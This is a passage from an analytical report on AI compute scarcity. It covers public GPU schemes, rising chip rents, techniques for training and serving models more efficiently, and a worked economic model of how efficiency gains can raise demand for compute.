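The Indian government owns few of the chips it allocates. Private cloud companies offer GPUs at agreed rates, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, which is less than a dollar. That is much lower than the market price, but Indian universities were still complaining of shortages in November 2026.

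For comparison, *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites 200,000 GPUs for Colossus, xAI's Memphis cluster.

| Scheme or machine | AI chips | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Equivalent of 5,000 H100s (early estimate) | Gained an operations centre in September |
| Lux, United States | More than 4,000 | Opened in November |
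| Solstice, United States | 100,000 planned | Still in early development in July |
| JUPITER, EU | About 24,000 | Call for larger sites, July to November |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | More time for start-ups |
| IndiaAI scheme | About 38,000 (late 2025) | Universities reported shortages in November |
| Colossus, one commercial cluster | 200,000 (2025) | – |

The public systems already running have fewer than 80,000 chips in total, less than half of what one company had in one city in 2025. The total is only a rough guide because the chips differ in speed.

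### What a fixed grant buys

By SemiAnalysis's figures, the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in the year to October 2026. Suppose a laboratory has a grant of $100,000 for computing, and the rent rises from $2.00 to $3.20 an hour. The grant used to buy 50,000 hours and now buys 31,250. In general:

share of the former hours = 1 ÷ (1 + price rise) = 1 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5%

The laboratory has lost 37.5 per cent of its compute. To finish the planned work, it needs either $60,000 more or a method that gets the same results with 37.5 per cent fewer hours.

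An award in GPU-hours protects researchers from rising rents. A team with 50,000 hours on a public machine keeps all of them when rents go up, and the government pays the higher price only when it buys its next machine. Among NAIRR's donations, Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits, which buy less if its prices rise, while another partner pledged a million GPU-hours, a quantity that doesn't change with prices. The protection is incomplete because an hour on an ageing chip gets less done than an hour on a new one, and a public machine may run for five years or more.

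Subsidised prices also put a scheme's supply of chips at risk. If market rents rise above the government's agreed rate, a provider earns more by renting to other customers and may offer the scheme fewer chips when its contract allows.

### Vouchers, priority and permits

A government could also give researchers vouchers to spend with any cloud provider. Researchers would get chips within days, without waiting for a new supercomputer, and could choose the type that suits their work. At $9 an hour, $100 million would buy about 11 million B200-hours, or 1,270 chips for a year. The world has the equivalent of millions of H100s, so a programme of this size would hardly affect prices. A much larger one would raise them, and some of the money would then benefit chip owners instead of getting researchers more compute. In the hypothetical market, a grant to the hospital had this effect, pushing the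 price from $3 to $4.50.

Vouchers also don't help a group that needs a few hundred linked chips for a week from a provider that only signs yearly contracts. The government would have to sign the yearly contract itself and divide the time among users, as the EU intends to do with its gigafactories.

Giving priority to health or emergency work would often disrupt little else, because the work needs little compute. ECMWF's AI ensemble, for example, needs only 13 chips for an hour a day. A cloud company could free that many chips by pausing jobs that aren't urgent. Interrupting a training run is more disruptive because a whole cluster may have to stop, so a sensible rule would exempt large runs.

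Deciding who qualifies is harder. A hospital might use a coding agent to repair its booking system, and a drug company might use a chatbot to draft a regulatory filing. Both could claim to be doing health work, and their competitors would quickly learn to make similar claims. An emergency rule is easier to enforce if the government names the users in advance, such as weather services and public-health agencies, and sets a time limit.

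Governments can add supply most directly by speeding up permits and grid connections. But chips were scarcer than buildings in 2026, so a data centre approved faster that year might stand half empty for a while. The benefit should come later, when new chip and memory plants are running. Governments can't wait until then to start, because permits and power lines take years. Faster approval also gives neighbours less time to object, and they may have to help pay for grid upgrades.

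### Limits on data centres and on use

CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction on ballots in 10 US states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B found one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota (*Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). Opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

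Developers can often move a rejected project to another town, so the world loses less compute than the rejected projects would have supplied. But moving takes time, and it makes the remaining sites with good power connections more valuable. Companies that already own data centres benefit because new competitors find it harder to build. The effect on total compute is probably small while chips are the bottleneck, but it could become serious around 2028 if many more places reject projects too.

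These voters were mostly protecting their own towns, but Wiesner and colleagues make a broader case for limits. They note that between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computation by 550 per cent while using only about 6 per cent more electricity, so electricity per unit of computation fell by roughly 84 per cent. They argue that this kept total energy use steady only because demand for services such as search and video eventually levelled off, and they doubt that demand for reasoning models will. If they're right, efficiency gains must be combined with explicit limits.

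Governments could use a cap or a tax to limit the environmental damage from computing. A cap would restrict the total energy available to data centres, or give people and institutions "compute budgets". A Pigouvian tax would charge users for the environmental damage they cause, so that they would use energy-intensive computing only when it was worth more to them than its price plus the damage. The cap fixes the quantity and leaves the price uncertain, while the tax does the reverse.

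Wiesner and colleagues also suggest that governments could steer compute by purpose. Heavy use of reasoning models could be restricted to work that demonstrably improves people's lives, such as cancer research or climate modelling, while uses such as holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment would be limited. Deciding what counts would be a problem here too, on a far larger scale. Providers would have to ask each customer why they want tokens, which is intrusive, and regulators would have to judge the answers. A tax avoids such judgements, but a rich advertiser can pay it more easily than a poor university.

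The proposal is meant to protect the environment, but it would make compute scarcer if the limits had any effect. Under an energy cap, users could still get twice the compute if new chips did twice as much work per kilowatt-hour. But at any given moment the cap would reduce the compute available, and in a market the remainder would go to whoever paid most. The coding firm would keep its chips, and the hospital would be more likely to lose out unless the government reserved a share for it. A cap in only one country would also push data centres abroad.

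Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer a proportionality test that weighs social benefits against environmental and social costs before any large deployment or major expansion of infrastructure. They also want independent checks in place of companies' own reports. These measures would give governments better information than most have now, and Wiesner and colleagues accept that neither caps nor taxes can work without good data on energy use. But fully assessing every big project would cause delays, so a government that also promises faster permits will have to hire enough assessors to do both.

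The case for limits depends on how strongly demand grows when AI becomes more efficient. Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand will grow very strongly, but they do not measure this growth. If they are wrong, a strict cap would hold back useful work for a smaller environmental gain than they expect.

### Whether public compute relieves scarcity

Public compute relieves scarcity for the people who receive it. But if the government buys existing chips for the hospital, the studio goes without them instead, just as it did with the grant in the hypothetical market. All three buyers can get what they want only if the government's order leads a manufacturer to make extra chips.

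Most public purchases in 2026 probably didn't increase the number of chips made. Memory and packaging plants were selling all they could make, so if the Energy Department hadn't taken the chips in Lux, another AMD customer presumably would have. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for its gigafactories, which gives it a place in the queue but doesn't itself increase production.

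It is harder to judge whether private investment in public projects adds compute. Argonne wants a science centre with the computing power of 100,000 GPUs, and expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The laboratory can offer land, which may help if commercial sites are hard to find. But the investors might otherwise have put the money into a commercial data centre with the same chips. Public money raises a similar doubt, since the Genesis Mission began without additional funding and redirected what the Energy Department already had, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

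A government is most likely to add supply when it orders early and commits for years. TSMC and the memory makers have been slow to expand because customers exaggerate their needs. A signed public contract for chips in 2029 is more believable than a start-up's forecast, and a factory planned around it could be ready in time. The Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will also encourage European companies to design AI processors. A government that needs chips in six months can only take them from someone else or wait until sellers have some to spare, as they did in late November 2026, when suppliers were offering discounts on unsold servers. Public procurement is rarely quick enough to take advantage of such periods. The Energy Department, for example, announced Lux in October 2025 and opened it 13 months later.

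Sharing can ease scarcity without more chips. In May 2026 Argonne launched a service that runs AI models for scientists across the national laboratories, so they don't have to set up their own (MeriTalk, *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*). A busy shared service produces far more tokens per chip than a dozen lightly used racks in separate laboratories. The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, wants about three-quarters of the tokens used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers to come from open models, to keep costs down.

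## How efficiency gains save compute, and how large they are

Developers can save compute by training and running models more efficiently, chip designers can make each chip do more, and operators can leave fewer chips idle.

| Kind of gain | What changes | Bottleneck it mainly relieves |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Less arithmetic to produce a model of a given quality | Time on large linked clusters |
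| Cheaper serving | Less arithmetic or data movement per answer | Memory for long sessions, arithmetic for long prompts |
| Better chips | More work per chip | Wafers, memory, packaging and power |
| Fuller use of installed chips | Fewer idle hours and less waiting | The number of chips available today |

Three of these gains helped make GPT-2 XL much cheaper to train. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and training it cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach splits this roughly 70-fold saving into three factors. Chips did about ten times as much arithmetic per dollar, and Karpathy needed about a third as much arithmetic. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 mostly to running the chips closer to their rated speed. This last figure is shaky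 because some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

### Training a model with less arithmetic

Algorithmic progress in training is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method takes 1,000 chip-hours to reach a test score and a new one takes 250 to reach the same score on the same chips, the gain is fourfold. Despite the name, much of the gain can come from better training data.

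The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, efficiency rises about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

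More recent estimates vary even more. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year from the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

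These high figures include post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho's estimate covers only pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. But the high figures depend on guesses, because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. And a gain of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. The differences between their designs are far too small to explain such a gain, so better data or the larger size of recent training runs would have to explain most of it.

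Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest training budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

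Gundlach got a similar result from a public contest to train a small model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s, with the data and model size fixed. The results suggest a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, nearly all of it from doing less arithmetic. Contestants used the chips only about 10 per cent more efficiently, though the code they started from was already well tuned.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, which helps explain why small experiments find so much less progress than comparisons of real models. They took a small modern model, undid improvements such as its better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), and measured how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates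 for other improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023 in the work of Ho and colleagues.

Most of the difference comes from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extra compute improves a Transformer faster than it improves an LSTM, so the gap widens as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch made training 352 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels.

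Another gain that grows with scale came from a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this raised efficiency about 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. The other improvements contribute another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

The exact total is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates from these results to training runs many thousands of times larger. A conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold, twice the figure in the paper. The finding that large runs gain more is better supported, because the gap between the two designs was already widening within the range the researchers tested.

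| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of real models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models, new data and methods, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in February 2026 | 10-fold |
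| MIRI | Cheapest way to match an earlier level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

A university that trains small models has gained much less from new methods than a company with a huge cluster. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that new methods gave about a 20-fold gain over the whole period. Better chips alone would have given about a 32-fold gain in ten years.

Better data might partly offset the bias towards large scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text as well as the good text. The bias may also reflect researchers' goals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute could lead to methods that make ever better use of small runs.

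A better training method also frees less compute than its reported savings suggest. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, so halving their cost would have saved only about 5 per cent of that spending, unless the method also made experiments cheaper. A better method often would, since many experiments are small training runs, but one that works only at large scale would save little on them.

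### Serving the same answer with less hardware

Serving techniques save arithmetic, memory or both, and some save one at the expense of the other.

**Mixture-of-experts** models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks a few experts, and only those run. Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, an 18-fold reduction in arithmetic. The real gain is smaller, because an ordinary model that used all 671 billion would probably be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, credit the design with about a twofold gain in training efficiency.

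The design saves little memory. The chips still have to hold every expert, and when hundreds of people use the model at once, their tokens together use nearly all the experts. A busy rack therefore has to read almost the whole model from memory at every step.

**Lower precision** means storing each number with fewer bits. The trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6, the model in the earlier rack example, take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. At eight bits they would take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the rack would need about 1,740 milliseconds instead of 870 to fetch them for a 1,000-token answer. With 100 users, the rack spends nearly all its time fetching parameters, so going from eight bits to four almost doubles output. But with too few bits, rounding errors make the answers worse.

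**Compressing the stored context** similarly shrinks the KV cache, the numbers a model keeps for every token it has read. Google's TurboQuant, from 2026, is one such method. Kimi K2.6 already stores a compact version of the cache. This makes attention during decode take three to four times as much arithmetic, according to Epoch AI, but the chips have much less data to move and usually have spare computing capacity at that stage.

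Compressing the cache matters most for agents, because their sessions are long. If engineers could halve the size of K2.6's cache again without making its answers worse, a GB200 rack would hold about 2,800 long sessions instead of 1,400. The rack couldn't generate tokens for all of them at full speed, but the gain would still be valuable because memory was probably the scarcest part of an AI chip in 2026.

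**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT, although distillation requires the large model to be trained first. The saving on each request was much smaller, because the compute needed per token falls roughly in line with the number of parameters.

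The overlap in the earlier rack calculation comes from **chunked prefill**, which splits prompts into pieces that the chips can process while generating answers for other users.

**Speculative decoding** uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, so each correct guess saves the large model a pass. The best versions make decoding about three times as fast, but Epoch AI estimates the overall gain at only 1.6- to 2-fold because reading the prompt takes as long as before.

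Take the rack with 869 users and no overlap between the stages. It spends 869 milliseconds reading prompts and 1,303 writing answers, or 2,172 in all. Making the writing three times as fast cuts it to 434 milliseconds and the total to 1,303, which is a gain of 1.67-fold. In general:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (prefill share + decode share ÷ 3)

On this rack, prefill takes 40 per cent of the time and decode 60 per cent, so cutting decode time to a third makes the rack 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 1.67, times as fast. Epoch AI's range corresponds to decode shares of 56 to 75 per cent. Even if decode took no time, the rack would be only 2.5 times as fast.

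Combining techniques is often disappointing too. The same formulas give these times for one full cycle:

| Technique | 400 users | 869 users |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,468 ms | 2,172 ms |
| Chunked prefill only | 1,069 ms | 1,304 ms |
| Speculative decoding only | 756 ms | 1,303 ms |
| Both | 600 ms | 1,304 ms |

With 400 users, the two techniques together make the rack about 2.4 times as fast. With 869 users, either one alone gives the full gain, because the arithmetic units are then busy all the time. Vendors often list each technique's savings separately, and multiplying them can give a figure that no real system would reach.

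### Getting more from each new chip

Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). In a shortage, how much a chip can do with the scarcest parts matters more than compute per dollar. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as an H200 with about twice the memory, or about four times as many per gigabyte. The GB300 delivered only half of the predicted throughput with Kimi K3, so its advantage per gigabyte might be closer to twofold for that model.

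Rental prices suggest that many customers gain less than this. In late November 2026, an H200 cost 60 per cent as much per hour as a B300, a close relative of the GB300. Few customers would pay that if a B300 did eight times as much of their work, unless they couldn't get one. Some probably couldn't, and others run jobs that benefit less from the new design.

A new chip also doesn't speed up the old ones, so the gain arrives only as fast as factories can deliver new chips. The price of renting an old chip may not fall at all. The cloud company Lambda charged about $3.44 an hour for an H100 in 2024, and the median advertised rate in October 2026 was $3.53. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that two years of newer chips had made the H100 cheaper to rent.

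### Putting idle chips to work

Chips can stand idle even when customers have rented all of them. A company may keep some free for busy hours or hold on to a contract in case it needs the chips later. Demand for chatbots also falls at night. And a large training job can't start until its whole block of linked chips is free.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips and the next job needs 800. Only 500 are free, and the others will be busy for six more hours. Leaving the 500 idle until then would waste 3,000 chip-hours. Scheduling software can use the idle chips to run jobs that will finish within six hours, but it needs a rough estimate of how long each job will take. If users overestimate to be safe, some of those chip-hours still go unused.

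Chips also lose time during a job waiting for memory, other chips or software. In the test runs behind Epoch AI's rack calculation, they reached only 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other. Neither figure counts the hours when chips had no work.

Pooling can free whole racks. If four laboratories each run Kimi K2.6 on their own rack, with 100 users apiece, the earlier formula gives each user up to 1,090 tokens a second. If all 400 users share one rack, each still gets 935. The laboratories give up 14 per cent of their speed and free three of the four racks, which makes 216 chips available for other work. Pooling wouldn't help laboratories whose racks were already full, or a hospital that has to keep its data on site.

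Operators can gain only a limited amount by keeping clusters busier. Raising a cluster from 50 to 80 per cent busy adds 60 per cent to its output, about as much as a year of the training progress that Patel and Han measured. But the operator can't repeat that gain the next year, because going from 80 to 100 per cent would add only another 25 per cent. Running at full capacity would also leave no room for a sudden rush of users.

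### Why falling prices are a poor measure of saved compute

AI companies publish their token prices but rarely reveal how much compute a token takes. People therefore often treat a fall in price as an efficiency gain of the same size. Several things can move the price:

price of a task = tokens used × compute per token × cost of compute × markup

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens for a task, which comes to 1 cent. Its successor costs $2 per million tokens and needs half as much compute per token, but it reasons at length and uses 10,000 tokens for the same task. The price per token has fallen by 80 per cent, but the task now costs 2 cents and takes five times as much compute.

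Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated the cost of running whole tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025, so their figures account for longer answers. The cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone with the hardware can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. A faster price fall across all models than among open-weight ones therefore suggests shrinking markups. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

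| Part of the yearly fall in price | Graduate-level science test | Competition mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, credited to better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The total fall was more than twice as large for mathematics. Competition explains nearly all of that difference, and the part credited to algorithms was almost the same.

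The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science test. It covers only models that offered the best value at release. Across all open-weight models, the researchers found no clear algorithmic gain on that test. The remainder also includes anything else that made serving cheaper, such as fuller racks.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability fell, but the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models were often larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this is partly unavoidable, because harder tasks often need more steps.

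Token prices diverged from hardware costs even more clearly in 2026. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by early September, according to data from the spending-software company Ramp, reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Chip rents rose over much of the same period, so cheaper hardware can't explain the drop. OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, and customers were switching to simpler models. Some of the price cuts may have followed real savings in compute, but Ramp's figures can't separate those from lower profit margins.

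*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger fall in prices on OpenRouter, where the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Improvements in algorithms and hardware at the rates in the table for the science test would account for only about a 21-fold fall over two years. That leaves a factor of almost 50, though the comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ. Lower markups and unusually fast technical progress among models of this class could each explain some of the gap.

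Yet the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, staying close to $1 per million tokens for prompts and between about $2 and $4 for answers. Customers were buying better models instead of paying less for the old ones. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on a capability index in January and 0.44 in December, when the best model scored just over 0.7. AI companies encouraged this shift by launching new models at the price of the old ones. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost almost the same.

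The compute behind each token can change even when the average price is steady. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score, and that providers charged very different prices for the same open-weight model. Some providers offer faster service, but the model does the same arithmetic wherever it runs. The averages also leave out discounts for reusing a stored prompt, which matter a lot for agents, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers.

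A 3.2-fold yearly gain in serving efficiency would be just enough for supply to keep up with tenfold growth in token use if customers kept using models of the same quality and writing prompts of the same length. But in 2025 they moved to better models. By the summer of 2026, some businesses were moving to less advanced ones, and the most advanced models' share of tokens in Ramp's data fell from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September.

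## When a saving in compute raises demand for it

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, a book about how long Britain's coal would last. At the time, a good steam engine turned only about a sixth of its coal's energy into work, and an open fireplace lost at least four-fifths of its heat up the chimney. Many people expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make up for a shrinking supply, but Jevons thought greater efficiency would lead Britain to burn more coal. "It is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption," he wrote. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, and people often invoke it when a new method makes AI cheaper to run.

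### Jevons on coal

Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, making iron becomes more profitable. Investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. He argued that the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the better design saves.

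His main example was Scotland, where the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while ironmakers' total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than 30-fold. Cheaper iron surely explains some of that growth, but Britain was also building railways and would have wanted more iron anyway. The figures don't show how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces.

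The steam engine shows more clearly how efficiency can create demand. Thomas Savery's early engines wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run them, so in total they burned almost no coal. Over the following century, engineers got ten to fifteen times as much work from each bushel of coal, and at each stage new uses became profitable. Jevons expected the steam plough to be next. It cost about as much to run as a team of horses, so a slightly more efficient engine would have created a new use for coal.

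Jevons made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. A household with a better grate would mostly just burn less. He also accepted that an efficiency gain might not raise coal use within a single industry, but thought progress in one industry would increase activity in most others.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that greater use cancels out. If a better method is expected to save 100 chips but extra use takes up 20 of them, the rebound is 20 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox or backfire.

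Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, a paper on energy, describe three ways in which rebound happens. Applied to AI, they are:

- **Direct rebound.** A service gets cheaper, so people use more of it. A programmer gives a cheaper coding agent more tasks.
- **Indirect rebound.** People spend the money they save on something else that uses the same resource. The programmer's employer puts the savings into generating videos.
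- **Economy-wide rebound.** Prices and output adjust across many industries. Cheaper software, for example, helps other companies launch products that run on AI.

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives a break-even rule. If an efficiency gain cuts the resource used per task by a share η, the number of tasks has to rise by a fraction η/(1 − η) to cancel the saving. Tasks would have to increase by 25 per cent after a 20 per cent saving, double after a 50 per cent saving, and rise tenfold after a 90 per cent saving.

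Most energy savings don't backfire by raising total energy use. Sorrell (2007) reviewed more than 500 studies and reports in *The Rebound Effect* and concluded that direct rebound for home heating and cars in rich countries was probably below 30 per cent. Economy-wide rebound might often exceed 50 per cent, though that estimate came from a few flawed models. Backfire seemed more likely for general-purpose technologies that producers adopt at an early stage, such as steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth, than for products such as home insulation.

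AI as a whole looks more like the steam engine, because companies in many industries are still finding uses for it. But some uses are more like insulation. If software needs half as much compute to read a breast scan, a screening programme won't scan twice as many people.

### How the effect depends on demand and supply

A small model shows when a saving in compute raises the rental price of compute and when it lowers that price. Let h be the amount of AI work that one unit of compute delivers. It starts at 1 and rises to 2 if a method halves the compute needed for each answer. Let w be the rental price of a unit of compute, so the compute for one unit of AI work costs w/h.

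The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which use of AI rises when its price falls by 1 per cent. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the compute on offer rises when the rental price rises by 1 per cent. Both are constant in the model, and A and B set the sizes of demand and supply.

1. The AI work that people want is A·(w/h)^(−e).
2. Each unit of work takes 1/h units of compute, so they demand A·w^(−e)·h^(e−1) units of compute.
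3. Owners supply B·w^s units.
4. The market balances when the two are equal, which means that w^(e+s) = (A/B)·h^(e−1).

An efficiency gain therefore multiplies the rental price and total compute by these factors:

rental price: h^((e−1)/(e+s))

total compute: h^(s(e−1)/(e+s))

Efficiency raises the rental price only if e is greater than 1. In that case, the amount of AI work people want grows by more than the gain in efficiency, so they need more compute. If e is 1, the two grow equally and the demand for compute doesn't change. If the stock of chips is fixed, s and the second exponent are both zero, so efficiency can change the rental price but not total compute.

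Suppose efficiency doubles while the stock is fixed. If e is 1.5, the rental price rises by a factor of 2^(0.5/1.5), or about 1.26. If e is 0.5, the price falls by half, because the factor is 2^(−0.5/0.5). The table also shows what happens when supply can respond.

| e | s | Rental price | Total compute | AI work done | Compute cost per unit of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | up 26% | unchanged | doubles | down 37% |
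| 0.5 | 0 | halves | unchanged | doubles | down 75% |
| 1 | any | unchanged | unchanged | doubles | halves |
| 1.5 | 2 | up 10% | up 22% | up 144% | down 45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | down 13% | down 24% | up 52% | down 56% |

In the first row, renting a chip costs 26 per cent more, so compute has become scarcer by the usual measure. But the same chips now do twice as much work, so each unit of work costs less. An efficiency gain can therefore still be worthwhile when rents rise after it. The higher rents hurt those who rent chips for work that hasn't become more efficient.

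The supply elasticity depends on how long suppliers have to respond. Over a few months the stock of chips is nearly fixed, so the rows with a supply elasticity of zero fit that period better, and the rows with a supply elasticity of 2 fit later years better. If e is 1.5, rents jump at first and then fall partway back as manufacturers deliver more chips.

All these changes are relative to what would have happened without the efficiency gain. In a growing market, a 24 per cent drop in total compute would mean that manufacturers add fewer chips than they otherwise would have, without anyone having to scrap existing ones.

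Whether a saving in compute raises demand for it depends on whether e is above or below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) lists published estimates of e for cloud computing, some above 1 and some below.

### Two uses competing for the same chips

One user's efficiency gain can also take compute away from another. Suppose coding agents and medical research each use 50 units of a fixed stock of 100. Coding agents become twice as efficient, and their elasticity is 1.5. Medical research gains nothing and has an elasticity of 0.8. With the starting rent set at 1, the market balances when:

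50·w^(−1.5)·2^(0.5) + 50·w^(−0.8) = 100

Solving this gives a rental price about 17 per cent higher. Medical research falls to about 44 units of compute, and coding agents take the other 56. The medical researchers now spend 3 per cent more than before and get 12 per cent less compute, although their own work hasn't changed. If they instead had a fixed grant, they would always spend the same amount, which means an elasticity of exactly 1, and their compute would fall to about 43 units.

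Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| What happens | Rental price | Coding compute | Medical compute | Medical work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gain | – | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Coding doubles its efficiency, e = 1.5 | up 17% | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| The same, but coding has e = 0.5 | down 21% | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| The same as the second row, but supply elasticity is 2 | up 6% | 65 | 48 | 48 |
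| Both double their efficiency, fixed stock | up 11% | 60 | 40 | 80 |

If demand for coding agents is inelastic, their efficiency gain frees 10 units for medical research. If demand is elastic and chipmakers can respond, medical research gets back more than half of the compute it lost. In the last row, medical research has less compute than in any other case but does 60 per cent more work than before. A small user can therefore protect itself by becoming more efficient, even if that doesn't lower the rent.

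Many of the largest savings in compute mostly help big training runs or language models, so some laboratories can't use them and still have to pay the higher rent.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, prices rise or fall until everyone willing to pay gets compute. In practice, many customers have fixed contracts, and AI companies often limit use instead of raising prices. If a provider has a long queue at its posted price, an efficiency gain lets it serve more people without changing that price. Users who pay a flat monthly fee respond to higher usage limits rather than lower prices. If a provider keeps the whole saving as profit, its customers have no reason to use more.

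Compute also comes in several kinds. A method that halves the arithmetic doesn't double h if memory limits how many users a rack can serve. It may still help jobs limited by arithmetic, so the effects could differ between chips with more memory and those with less.

Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that ignoring the price of better equipment overstates the rebound, because a more efficient machine may cost more to buy. This applies more to new accelerators than to better software, which can run on chips the operator already has. They also point out that efficiency responds to price. When rents are high, engineers work harder to save compute, so rents and efficiency can rise together even if the efficiency gains didn't push rents up.

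Demand also depends on how long users have to wait. A ten-minute wait for an answer discourages very long reasoning even if the tokens are free. Techniques that make a model faster can therefore attract more use without lowering the price.

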